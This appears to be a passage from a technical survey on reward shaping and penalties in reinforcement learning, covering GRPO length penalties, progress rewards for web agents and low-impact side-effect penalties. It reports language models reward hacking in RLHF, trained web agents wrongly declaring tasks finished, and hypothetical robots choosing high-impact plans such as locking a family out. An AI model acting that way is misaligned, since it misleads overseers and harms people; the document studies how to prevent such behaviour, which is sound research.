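Laud describes a learner that takes advantage of a short horizon of H steps. In each new state, it tries every H-step policy often enough to identify a good first action. It then marks the state as known, takes that action whenever it returns, and moves on to the states that follow. Learning time depends on the number of states within the horizon, not on the size of the whole problem. That number can grow exponentially with H, so shortening the horizon by even a few steps may greatly reduce the experience needed.

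The ideal shaping reward in this theory is what Laud calls opportunity value, the gain from being in the next state instead of the current one. It reduces the reward horizon to 1 and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Like Ng and colleagues' ideal potential, it requires the true value function, so Laud used approximations, such as potentials built from subgoals. In a gridworld and a simulated two-legged walker, he found that a shorter reward horizon led to faster learning.

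Jeon and colleagues describe a related result from Westenbroek and colleagues, who trained physical robots with a discount factor of zero. Such a learner considers only the immediate reward, so this works only if shaping has reduced the reward horizon to about 1. When the function used for shaping was too inaccurate, Westenbroek and colleagues had to raise the discount factor.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measures difficulty by the effective horizon, which accounts for the agent's early random behaviour. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps a planner must look ahead to find the best action if it judges the states at the end of that search by playing on at random from them. In the corridor, one step is enough, given sufficient random trials, because random play reaches the dock sooner from a closer cell. A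 narrow bridge is harder because random play on it usually ends in a fall, so the planner rates the bridge poorly until it looks far enough ahead to see the other side.

They computed this measure for 155 deterministic problems from common benchmarks, including short versions of Atari games. It tracked the performance of PPO and a neural-network Q-learner better than earlier measures did, and it could also predict the effects of reward shaping. A designer could therefore check whether a potential makes good actions look good to an agent that still behaves almost randomly.

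Shaping can also reduce the experience an agent needs by ruling out states it never has to visit. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, start from a learner that gives itself a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. This bonus makes it explore systematically, but without other information it may have to visit nearly every state. For example, if it starts in the middle of a maze, it will explore both halves even though the goal is in only one.

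Gupta and colleagues give this learner a rough estimate Ṽ of the best achievable value, together with a factor β such that the true value never exceeds βṼ. The learner caps its optimistic estimates at βṼ and makes its exploration bonuses smaller where Ṽ is small. Suppose it has found a route worth 0.9, and Ṽ is 0.2 in an unexplored side passage. With β = 2, the passage can be worth at most 0.4, so the learner never has to enter it. With β = 5, the passage could be worth as much as 1, so the learner has to explore it.

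The theorem concerns regret, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the beginning. Over T episodes, the regret from states that the estimate rules out grows only with the logarithm of T. The faster-growing part, proportional to √T, depends on the states that remain, and a sharper estimate leaves fewer of them.

This result doesn't carry over directly to potential-based shaping, because Gupta and colleagues' learner never adds a potential difference to its rewards. It uses the estimate to cap the values it learns and to limit where it explores. A learner that receives the same estimate as a potential has no such cap, so it may still search the whole side passage before leaving it.

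## Do graded rewards and penalties help in training language models?

A language model learning to solve math problems usually has a sparse reward. It may write thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) before it receives a single score for its final answer. Designers have added graded terms to this reward, for example to keep answers short or to give credit for partial progress. Whether these terms help depends heavily on how the training method turns rewards into updates to the model.

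### Comparing answers within a group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that works without a critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and a program scores them. The advantage of an answer with reward r is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the tokens of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and a share p of the group is right, the formula gives a right answer √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)), as *SPPO* (2026) shows. For a group of 16:

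| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows all the rewards are equal, so the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026). *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, whatever the model's parameters are. That leaves only the KL penalty, which many set-ups include to keep the model close to its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 problems, each of which a small model had answered 512 times, either always correctly or always wrongly. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

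When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the plateau problem recurs. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time could learn from its rare successes, but 85 per cent of its groups won't contain one. The reward is also flat when all 16 answers are right, but then the model is already doing what the designer wants.

A graded term breaks both kinds of tie. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the term hardly matters when the rest of the reward is equal across the group. In a group of two, rewards of 0 and 0.001 give advantages of −1 and 1, just as rewards of 0 and 1 do. A term that has only a slight effect in a mixed group can therefore determine the whole update in a group that would otherwise be tied.

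### A soft limit on length

The best-known graded penalty in this field comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system that Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University built on GRPO. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. The model must stop at 20,480 tokens, and an answer cut off there normally counts as wrong. Yu and colleagues argue that punishing these answers adds noise, because sound reasoning can lose points just for being long.

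Their "soft overlong punishment" is a clipped linear penalty. For an answer of n tokens, it adds:

- 0 if n is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − n)/4,096 if n is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if n is greater than 20,480

An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway up the ramp and loses 0.5 points, so it earns 0.5 if it is right and −1.5 if it is wrong. Even at 20,480 tokens, a right answer earns 0, more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The penalty is capped at 1, which is less than the 2-point gap between right and wrong answers, so a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. Since generation stops at 20,480 tokens, no answer reaches the flat region beyond the ramp.

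The penalty's effect on training depends on the other answers in the group. In a group with eight right and eight wrong answers, all under 16,384 tokens except for one right answer of 18,432, the long answer has an advantage of 0.54, compared with 1.06 for the other right ones. Training still reinforces it, but about half as strongly. If 15 of the 16 answers are right, the long one's reward falls below the group's mean, and training makes that answer less probable.

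#### Dropping groups without a signal

Yu and colleagues also deal with tied groups directly. As training goes on, the model gets all 16 answers right on more prompts, so fewer prompts in each batch contribute to the update. Their "dynamic sampling" discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. This takes more sampling, but *DAPO* reports that the model reached the same performance in less time because it needed fewer training steps.

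Dropping a group doesn't create a training signal for that prompt, so a problem the model never solves remains unsolved, and the computing power goes to problems it sometimes solves. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other approaches. One predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before the model writes any answers. Another gives the answers in tied groups non-zero advantages, whose size depends on the model's uncertainty about each token.

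The filter checks only whether answers are right, so it discards a group whose 16 answers are all right, even if half of them are too long. GRPO could learn from such a group because the length penalty makes the rewards differ. The penalty therefore affects training only in groups with both right and wrong answers, where correctness accounts for most of the differences in reward.

#### What the ablations show

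Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and added their techniques one after another. The scores are percentages on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts:

| Technique added | Score |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 |
| Allow larger increases for improbable tokens | 38 |
| Soft length penalty | 41 |
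| Give every token equal weight in the update | 42 |
| Drop uniform groups | 50 |

The complete system clearly did better than plain GRPO, and the score rose at every step. But the length penalty's 3-point gain was measured after two other techniques had been added, one of which already dealt with overlong answers. If two techniques fix the same fault, the gain is attributed to whichever was added first. The 8-point gain from dropping uniform groups may also depend on the four earlier changes.

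Measuring what the length penalty contributes to the finished system would require removing only that penalty and training again. Testing every combination of the five techniques would take 32 training runs, plus repeats of each to measure the variation between runs. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces the noise in the test but not this variation, which the table doesn't include. The exam has only thirty problems, so 3 points is about one problem.

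### When a length penalty costs accuracy

DAPO's penalty does not affect most answers, but many later methods penalise length from the first token to reduce the compute used for reasoning. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form as the accuracy reward minus a weighted function of length, typically linear or exponential.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared several such rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO in groups of 16 for up to 1,200 steps. In the simplest version, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and every answer lost 0.3 × n/8,192 points for its n tokens. The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems:

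| Reward | Training step | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Accuracy only | 1,000 | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Linear penalty on all answers | 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Linear penalty on all answers | 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short right answers, first run | 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short right answers, second run | 1,200 | 59.6% | 591 |

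With the linear penalty, the model first became more concise with little loss of accuracy. Its accuracy then collapsed, falling from 30 per cent to zero on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME.

The model seems to have ended up worse even by the standard of the reward it trained on. At step 400, an accuracy of 0.868 minus a length penalty of about 0.120 gives an average reward of 0.75. At step 1,200, the same calculation gives 0.66. These are rough figures from test problems, but they suggest that the fault lies more in the learning process than in how the reward weighs brevity against accuracy.

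#### Breaking a tie in the wrong direction

Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to the way GRPO normalises rewards. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, an accuracy reward scores them equally and the model learns nothing from them. With a length penalty, the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage, so the model learns to stop sooner. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the same penalty pushes the model toward shorter answers more weakly but steadily.

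They also claim that the advantages can grow without bound as the answers become equal in length, but no standardised score in a group of 16 can be larger than about 3.9. Their derivation does show that the weight of the penalty cancels out in a group of wrong answers, which is almost as troublesome. A weight of 0.01 has the same effect there as a weight of 0.3, so a designer can't make the penalty harmless by making it small.

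To test the explanation, Lee and colleagues gave right answers a bonus for brevity and varied the weight of the length term on wrong answers. All three runs with a weight above zero collapsed, even at 0.01. But the formula printed for these runs penalizes short wrong answers, while the explanation depends on a penalty for long ones. Either the formula contains a misprint or the explanation doesn't fit the runs. One of the two runs with a weight of zero also collapsed, so the length term on wrong answers can't be the only cause. Lee and colleagues suggest that the bonus can also make right answers too short.

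Across all their comparisons, the model collapsed in all eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and in one of six with a threshold penalty or a length term on right answers only. A threshold penalty stops acting once all the answers are short enough. This is a better reason to consider it safe than the one they give, which is that its slope is zero almost everywhere. GRPO never uses the slope of the reward. It compares the rewards of sampled answers, which differ whenever some answers are over the limit and others are not. DAPO's ramp also stops acting once all the answers are short enough, because it is flat below 16,384 tokens.

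ACOER rewards brevity only in correct answers. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average, raises the weight of the brevity bonus in steps of 2 per cent while accuracy holds up, and cuts it by 5 per cent when accuracy drops by 2 points or more. This adjustment resembles the self-adjusting multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning. The model reached 88.4 per cent accuracy with 2,134 tokens, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. The evidence comes from one small model and very few repeated runs.

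When answers get shorter under a length penalty, the penalty may not be the only cause. Training on accuracy alone shortened the answers by 26 per cent. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that training with a low limit on total length may itself teach a model to write less, whatever the reward. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that some complicated reward designs are poorly matched to the aim, and that simpler methods can do as well with fewer training resources.

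### Progress rewards for web agents

Progress toward a goal is harder to measure than length. An agent that operates websites may have to log in, find a page, change a setting and confirm it. It normally earns a reward only if the whole task succeeds. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found that their baseline agents got stuck midway in 42 to 49 per cent of cases, often repeating the same actions. Their training method, MiRA, adds a reward for progress.

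The potential comes from subgoals, which a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produces by splitting each task into steps. For "check my to-dos on GitLab and open the first one", the subgoals are logging in, going to the to-do list, reviewing it and opening the first item. A checker then goes through recorded runs and marks when the agent completed each subgoal.

Runs that ended in success supply the training labels. Progress starts at 0 and ends at 1, and rises in a straight line between one completed subgoal and the next. Suppose a run has three subgoals, the agent completes the first two at steps 2 and 4, and the run ends at step 9. The label is 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3, 0.67 at step 4 and 0.87 at step 7. The last stretch runs to the end of the episode, even if the agent meets the third subgoal earlier, so that the agent still has a direction while it finishes up. A second network learns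 to predict these labels from the task, the past actions and the current page. Its prediction P serves as the potential, and each step earns

r + 0.3 × [P(next state) − P(current state)].

The share of completed subgoals separated successful runs from failures well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in about 40 per cent of the successful runs, the agent found another way to succeed without completing every subgoal. Measured progress also rises in a straight line between subgoals, so a wasted click counts as much as a useful one.

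#### Where the guarantee is lost

Wang and colleagues accept that their method relaxes policy invariance, but they say that the shaping doesn't bias the agent away from the true task. The formula departs from potential-based shaping in several ways. It leaves out the discount factor, as Jeon and colleagues did with their running robot. The network that supplies P changes during training, but the formula lacks the correction that a changing potential requires. The potential also doesn't drop to zero when a run ends, so an agent that fails after making progress keeps the reward it earned for that progress.

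That last point can change which plan is best. Suppose an agent can either stop safely at a progress of 0.9 or try a risky route that succeeds 20 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves it with no progress. Ignoring discounting, stopping earns 0.27 points, while the risky route earns 0.2 × 1.3, or 0.26, on average. The agent therefore scores higher by stopping, even though only the risky route can complete the task.

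The shaping reward keeps influencing MiRA's agent throughout training because the main critic learns to predict only the chance of final success. In ordinary PPO, the critic can eventually cancel the potential out of the updates. MiRA limits the damage by giving the shaping reward a weight of 0.3, so all the progress in a task earns less than a third of the reward for success.

#### What it gained

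The test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website. All the trained versions of the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 began from the same examples:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 30.9% |
| DigiRL | 33.3% |
| WebRL | 35.1% |
| MiRA | 43.0% |

MiRA solved about 13 more tasks than WebRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method. Without the progress reward, MiRA levelled off at around 35 per cent, averaged over three runs, so the reward seems responsible for most of the gain. The gain was large on GitLab tasks, which follow a fixed procedure, but there was none on map tasks.

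This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of the larger model's knowledge, which enters through the subgoals. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent without any training when it received its own subgoals as a checklist while working. Breaking a task into steps can therefore help even if the steps aren't used as a reward.

The agent got stuck in about 21 per cent of runs with MiRA, compared with 25 per cent with WebRL and 33 per cent after training on examples only. But it more often stopped at the wrong place and declared the task finished, which happened in about 31 per cent of runs. Wang and colleagues observed this tendency in all their trained agents. They also note that the progress reward does not help an agent that never reaches the first subgoal.

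### Rewards that should level off

When training a language model from human feedback, the designer may want the reward to level off. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Beyond some point, it finds answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, but praised the beaches at length and never compared prices. Another answered a request for slides on aerospace chips with a jumble of technical words.

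Their remedy, called Preference as Reward, replaces the score r with

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)),

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer. At the start of training the two scores are about equal, so the reward is 0.5 and its slope is at its steepest, 0.25. With a lead of 5 points the reward is 0.993, and one more point adds only 0.004. The model thus has a strong incentive to improve at first and very little to chase extreme scores.

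Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its answers with those from before reinforcement learning. The win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark are adjusted for length:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
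| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

The cap used in clipping was tied to the running mean of the model's scores and rose as they rose, so the failure of clipping does not show that caps in general fail. In a separate test, a fixed cap on the score reduced reward hacking, and a lower cap reduced it more.

The right starting point for the plateau is less certain. The reward model's preferences matched the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. The sigmoid's slope at 0.8 is still nearly two thirds of its maximum, so it continues to push the model well into the unreliable range. Fu and colleagues leave open how quickly the reward should level off. They also found little improvement in the best version of the model reached at any point in training. The main benefit was that the model stayed good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training in time.

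The benefit was smaller with GRPO. When Llama3.1-8B was trained on the raw score, its win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as training continued. With the bounded reward, it still fell, but only to about 0.62. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the raw score, winning at a rate of 0.84 compared with 0.81 for the bounded reward. Fu and colleagues think bounded rewards help mainly by keeping the critic stable, and GRPO has no critic.

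GRPO's normalisation can also undo much of the effect of bounding the reward. Suppose three answers score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. Their bounded rewards are almost equal, at 0.9933, 0.9975 and 0.9991. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00. The raw scores would have given −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so training still pushes the model toward the highest score nearly as strongly as it would without the bound. Capping the lead at 5 points would make the three rewards exactly equal, and the update would be zero.

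## Should a limit on side effects be a threshold or a graded cost?

The penalties discussed so far apply to quantities a designer can name in advance, such as distance, speed or the length of an answer. Side effects are harder to penalise because no one can list them all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests a graded cost on "change to the environment" in general, so that an agent prefers ways of reaching its goal that disturb little else. It also mentions a threshold, in which the agent gets a limited "budget" of impact.

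### Putting a price on impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the graded version as

U = u − μR,

where u scores the agent's goal, R measures its impact on the world and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They recommend putting an upper bound on u, but not on R, to prevent the agent from accepting a huge impact in exchange for a huge gain.

Suppose u gives 1 point per paperclip and μ is 1. If building a factory over a city has an impact of a million, the agent will still build it to make two million paperclips. A larger μ only raises the number of paperclips that justifies the factory. Now suppose u rises to 1 at a hundred paperclips and stays there. Doing nothing scores 0, and no plan can gain more than 1 point, so any plan with an impact above 1/μ scores worse than doing nothing. Bounding u therefore turns the graded cost into a limit. Armstrong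 and Levinstein add that scores close to the bound should be fairly easy to reach, which lets the agent do useful work within the limit.

Measuring R is the harder part. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. To make the comparison meaningful, the signal that starts the AI could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. But even a harmless action changes the world in many ways. In their example, an AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election. They don't want this to count as high impact, because no one could have predicted it, so they compare the probabilities of different futures rather than the futures themselves.

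One of their measures describes the world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the most that switching on the AI changes the probability of any one combination of values. This R can't exceed 1, so μ has to be greater than 1 for the penalty to outweigh a goal worth 1 point. And if every combination is very improbable, even a sweeping change to the world may change each probability only slightly.

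Alex Turner and colleagues developed another approach, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an action for changing the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The designer chooses these goals, and the agent estimates how well it could pursue each one after the action and after doing nothing. The penalty is based on the size of the differences between the two estimates. If breaking a vase lowers the attainable value of one auxiliary goal from 0.8 to 0 and leaves three others unchanged, the average difference is 0.2. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

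### A budget and a price compared

Once a designer has a measure of impact, there are two obvious ways to use it, and Turner has compared them. Let B be the agent's impact allowance:

- With a budget, the agent chooses the plan with the highest u among those with R no greater than B.
- With a scaled penalty, the agent chooses the plan with the highest u − R/B. This is Armstrong and Levinstein's formula with μ = 1/B.

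Suppose a cleaning robot can do nothing, which has zero utility and zero impact, or carry out one of three plans. The last two columns show the values of B for which it chooses each plan:

| Plan | Utility | Impact | With a budget | With a scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean around the furniture | 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 10 |
| Move the furniture and clean under it | 0.7 | 3 | 3 to 30 | 10 to 90 |
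| Lock the family out to keep the floor clean | 1.0 | 30 | 30 or more | 90 or more |

Under either rule the robot does nothing if B is small enough, and ignores its impact if B is large enough. With the scaled penalty, it switches to a plan with higher utility u′ and higher impact R′ when

B > (R′ − R)/(u′ − u).

Moving the furniture adds 2 units of impact and 0.2 units of utility, so the switch comes at B = 10. Locking the family out adds another 27 units of impact and 0.3 units of utility, so that switch comes at B = 90. Each switch adds more impact per unit of utility than the one before.

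The scaled penalty can also make the robot skip a plan as B rises. If moving the furniture had a utility of only 0.51, it would beat cleaning around the furniture only once B passed 200, but locking the family out would do so once B passed 58. The robot would switch from the mildest plan to the worst one without moving the furniture. With a budget, it would still move the furniture for any B between 3 and 30.

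The weakness of a budget is that it doesn't penalize impact within the limit. Suppose B is 29 and the robot finds a plan with a utility of 0.71 and an impact of 29. With a budget, the robot chooses this plan over moving the furniture, adding 26 units of impact to gain 0.01 in utility. With the scaled penalty, the new plan scores −0.29 and moving the furniture scores 0.60, so the robot moves the furniture.

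#### Choosing the allowance

A designer can start with a small B and raise it slowly until the robot does something useful. This is safe only if reasonable plans become optimal well before catastrophic ones. Turner shows that the values of four numbers can guarantee such a gap: the highest impact of a reasonable plan, the lowest impact of a catastrophe, and the highest and lowest utilities of the reasonable plans.

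In the example, suppose the first two plans are reasonable and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Moving the furniture beats every plan with a utility below 0.5 once B exceeds 3/(0.7 − 0.5), or 15. Locking the family out can't beat doing nothing until B exceeds 30. The designer therefore knows, without calculating the value of B at which each plan becomes the best, that the robot will behave reasonably for any B between 15 and 30. The true range is wider, from 2 to 90, but finding it requires knowing all the plans.

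The guarantee concerns the ratio between those values of B, so it doesn't ensure that a starting value is safe. If the designer measured impact in units a hundred times as large, the three impacts would be 0.01, 0.03 and 0.3, and a robot with B = 1 would lock the family out. Turner suggests starting from the impact of something trivial, such as making one paperclip, and increasing B in steps of that size.

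#### Can enough utility buy any impact?

One critic of the scaled penalty imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. An agent with the scaled penalty would accept this plan for any ordinary value of B, while a budget would rule it out. Turner replied that utility is bounded between 0 and 1.

That answers the objection for the same reason that Armstrong and Levinstein bounded u. As long as doing nothing scores 0 and has no impact, a robot with the scaled penalty never chooses a plan whose impact exceeds the budget B, because even a perfect utility of 1 would leave a negative score. The robot also has a reason to reduce its impact below B. This works only if the designer has written a bounded utility function and the impact measure rates catastrophes as high-impact. A budget depends on that measure too.

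The two rules also differ if an accident leaves the robot with no option below B. A budget then doesn't rank the remaining options, like the ban on late arrivals in Ermon and colleagues' road example, so the designer needs a separate rule. Turner assumes that the agent does nothing in this case. The scaled penalty still favours less impact over more.

### Putting safety first, up to a threshold

A third rule, thresholded lexicographic ordering, ranks the objectives by importance. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal definition. For two objectives, the agent first compares the safety values of its options after clipping them at a threshold τ:

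min(Q_safety, τ).

It looks at the goal only to choose among options that tie. Suppose τ = −0.2 and an agent has three actions:

| Action | Safety value | After clipping | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −0.3 | −0.3 | 50 |
| Medium | −0.1 | −0.2 | 45 |
| Slow | 0 | −0.2 | 40 |

The medium and slow actions tie on safety, so the agent takes the medium one for its higher reward. The clipped value is shaped like a hinge penalty, but no amount of goal reward can outweigh it, so the agent would reject the fast action even if it earned a million points. If all its options are unsafe, the agent takes the safest one, unlike an agent with a budget.

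A threshold can also express preferences that no fixed price can. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, use a task called Space Traders, in which a ship travels from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg it can go directly, go indirectly or teleport. The aim is to be as fast as possible with at least an 88 per cent chance of completing the trip. These are five of the nine possible plans:

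| Way out, way back | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Teleport, teleport | 72% | 0 |
| Teleport, indirect | 85% | 8.5 |
| Direct, indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Indirect, direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Indirect, indirect | 100% | 22 |

The best plan is to go out directly and return indirectly. Suppose the designer instead scores each plan as w times its chance of success, minus its time. With w below about 67, the ship teleports both ways. Between about 67 and 90, it teleports out and returns indirectly. Above 90, it takes the indirect route both ways. No value of w selects the plan the designer wants, just as the scaled score never selected moving the furniture.

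#### Learning with a threshold

With a threshold, a learner may still fail to find that plan. From planet B, returning directly succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which seems to meet the requirement, and saves 2.1 units of time. An agent that applies the threshold at each step therefore chooses the direct return. That choice forces it to take the indirect route out, because two direct legs succeed only 81 per cent of the time. The whole trip then takes 19.9 units instead of 14.5. The right choice at B depends on the risk of the first leg, including the trips that never reached B.

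Errors in the learner's estimates add to the problem. If it underestimates the direct route back by slightly more than 2 percentage points, it will judge that route unacceptable. With a single score, as Ding and colleagues explain, a small error can only lead the agent to an action almost as good as the best one, but at a threshold the same error can make it switch to an action with very different consequences.

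Tercan and Prabhu note that thresholded versions of Q-learning lack its convergence guarantee because the Bellman equation doesn't hold for this ordering. They find that these learners fail in a class of common control tasks whose first objective is reaching a goal, and they propose a policy-gradient method instead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves convergence for value-based learners, but Tercan and Prabhu point out that it uses a strict ordering, which doesn't treat all values above a threshold as equal. If the agent can meet all its thresholds at once, their order stops mattering and the task becomes ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, where the self-adjusting multipliers apply.

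### Agents that measure lasting change

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) applied lexicographic ordering to side effects. The agents receive one reward for the task and another for safety. The safety reward comes from a potential computed from the observed state of the environment, so the designer doesn't have to specify one for each task.

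Suppose the potential is 0 when every door is closed and −1 when a door is open. Opening a door earns −1 and closing it earns +1, so an agent that closes every door it opens loses nothing. Without discounting, the safety rewards for a run add up to the last potential minus the first. In reward shaping, designers set that last potential to zero, but here it measures the lasting damage, so setting it to zero would remove the whole penalty.

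Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, trained agents again on the same four small tasks:

- **Breakable bottles:** The agent carries two bottles along a row of five cells. If it holds both at once, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each cell between the ends, and a dropped bottle breaks.
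- **Unbreakable bottles:** The task is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- **Sokoban:** A box blocks the way to the goal. On the quick route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. The longer route allows the agent to undo its push.
- **Doors:** The agent reaches the goal in six moves if it leaves doors open behind it, in eight if it closes them, or in ten if it goes around.

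Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and Smith and colleagues repeated every condition 100 times. They scored behaviour by a performance measure that the agents never received, which combined the task reward with penalties for lasting damage, such as 50 points for each bottle left on the ground.

#### The agent that wouldn't move

With breakable bottles, the thresholded agent sometimes stopped moving. While exploring, it would pick up both bottles, and it had no way to put one down. Carrying both to the other end meant about a 27 per cent chance of breaking one, which was more risk than its threshold allowed, while standing still involved no risk. The agent lost a point of task reward at every time step, but it considered task reward only when choosing among equally safe actions, so this loss could not make it move.

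In some runs, progress on the task levelled off around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. By then the agent was exploring less and rarely picked up both bottles. The trained agents carried the bottles one at a time and performed as well as any. But a trained agent could still freeze if it ended up holding both bottles for some other reason, such as a person handing it the second one.

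Shaping the task reward wouldn't get the agent moving, because this agent ignores the task reward whenever a safer action is available and would ignore the shaping too. Potential-based shaping would be harmless in principle. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) prove in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies* that it leaves the true Pareto front unchanged, which is the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

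### Curves in place of a threshold

Smith and colleagues tried replacing the threshold with curves that give extra weight to losses. An agent applies a curve f to its estimate of each objective, adds the results and chooses the action with the highest total. They call this a soft maximin approach. A strict maximin rule would look only at the worst-served objective, while the soft version gives that objective most of the weight. They tested four functions:

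| Function | Formula |
|---|---|
| SFELLA | ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, otherwise 1 − e^(−x) |
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) |
| LELA | x + 1 − e^(−x) |
| SEBA | x for the task, −x² for safety |

In the Doors task, leaving the doors open earns a task reward of 45 and a safety value of −1, while closing them earns 43 and 0. The plain sums are 44 and 43, so an agent that maximizes the sum leaves the doors open. Under SFELLA, the two extra points of task reward add only 0.04 (ln 46 − ln 44), while the safety value of −1 subtracts 1.72 (e − 1), so the agent closes the doors.

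ELA also has a plateau, because it turns 43 and 45 into numbers so close to 1 that standard floating-point arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1. The agent then can't tell the faster route from the slower one. ELA did well only on the task with breakable bottles. SEBA requires safety values of zero or less, but these tasks give +1 for undoing damage. SEBA squares that value, so it penalizes closing a door as much as opening it.

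#### Faster learning on three tasks

Smith and colleagues later published fuller results. Each cell in the table gives the average performance during learning, followed by the performance afterwards. The "impact × 100" column is a plain sum with the safety reward multiplied by 100, which amounts to Armstrong and Levinstein's formula with μ = 100.

| Task | Plain sum | Sum, impact × 100 | Threshold | SFELLA |
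|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5, then 27.4 | 6.1, then 36.0 | 1.8, then 36.0 | 6.5, then 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8, then 43.7 | 27.4, then 43.6 | 27.1, then 43.6 | 28.0, then 43.6 |
| Doors | −0.5, then 25.0 | 4.0, then 43.0 | 3.9, then 43.0 | 4.4, then 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −15.0, then −4.0 | 10.9, then 40.0 | 10.8, then 40.0 | −10.3, then 4.4 |

SFELLA scored higher than the threshold during learning on three of the four tasks, but the difference was large only on the breakable bottles task. After learning, the two performed equally well on those three tasks. On Sokoban, SFELLA averaged 4.4, which would be consistent with about one run in five finding the safe route. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent in this task may need to ensure safety before it tries to be fast.

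To test whether SFELLA learned faster because it responds to small differences, they rounded one of the two values before applying the curve. Coarser rounding worsened performance with breakable bottles, which supports the explanation, but coarser rounding of the safety value helped slightly when the bottles were unbreakable. They note that they had tuned the threshold for these tasks but not where the rounded steps began.

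With a weight of 100, the simple weighted sum matched the threshold's final performance on all four tasks and learned at least as fast. The designer has to find that weight, because the sum failed on Sokoban with a weight of 10. Still, these tasks give little reason to prefer a threshold or a special curve to a linear penalty that is steep enough.

#### Which rule survives a change of units?

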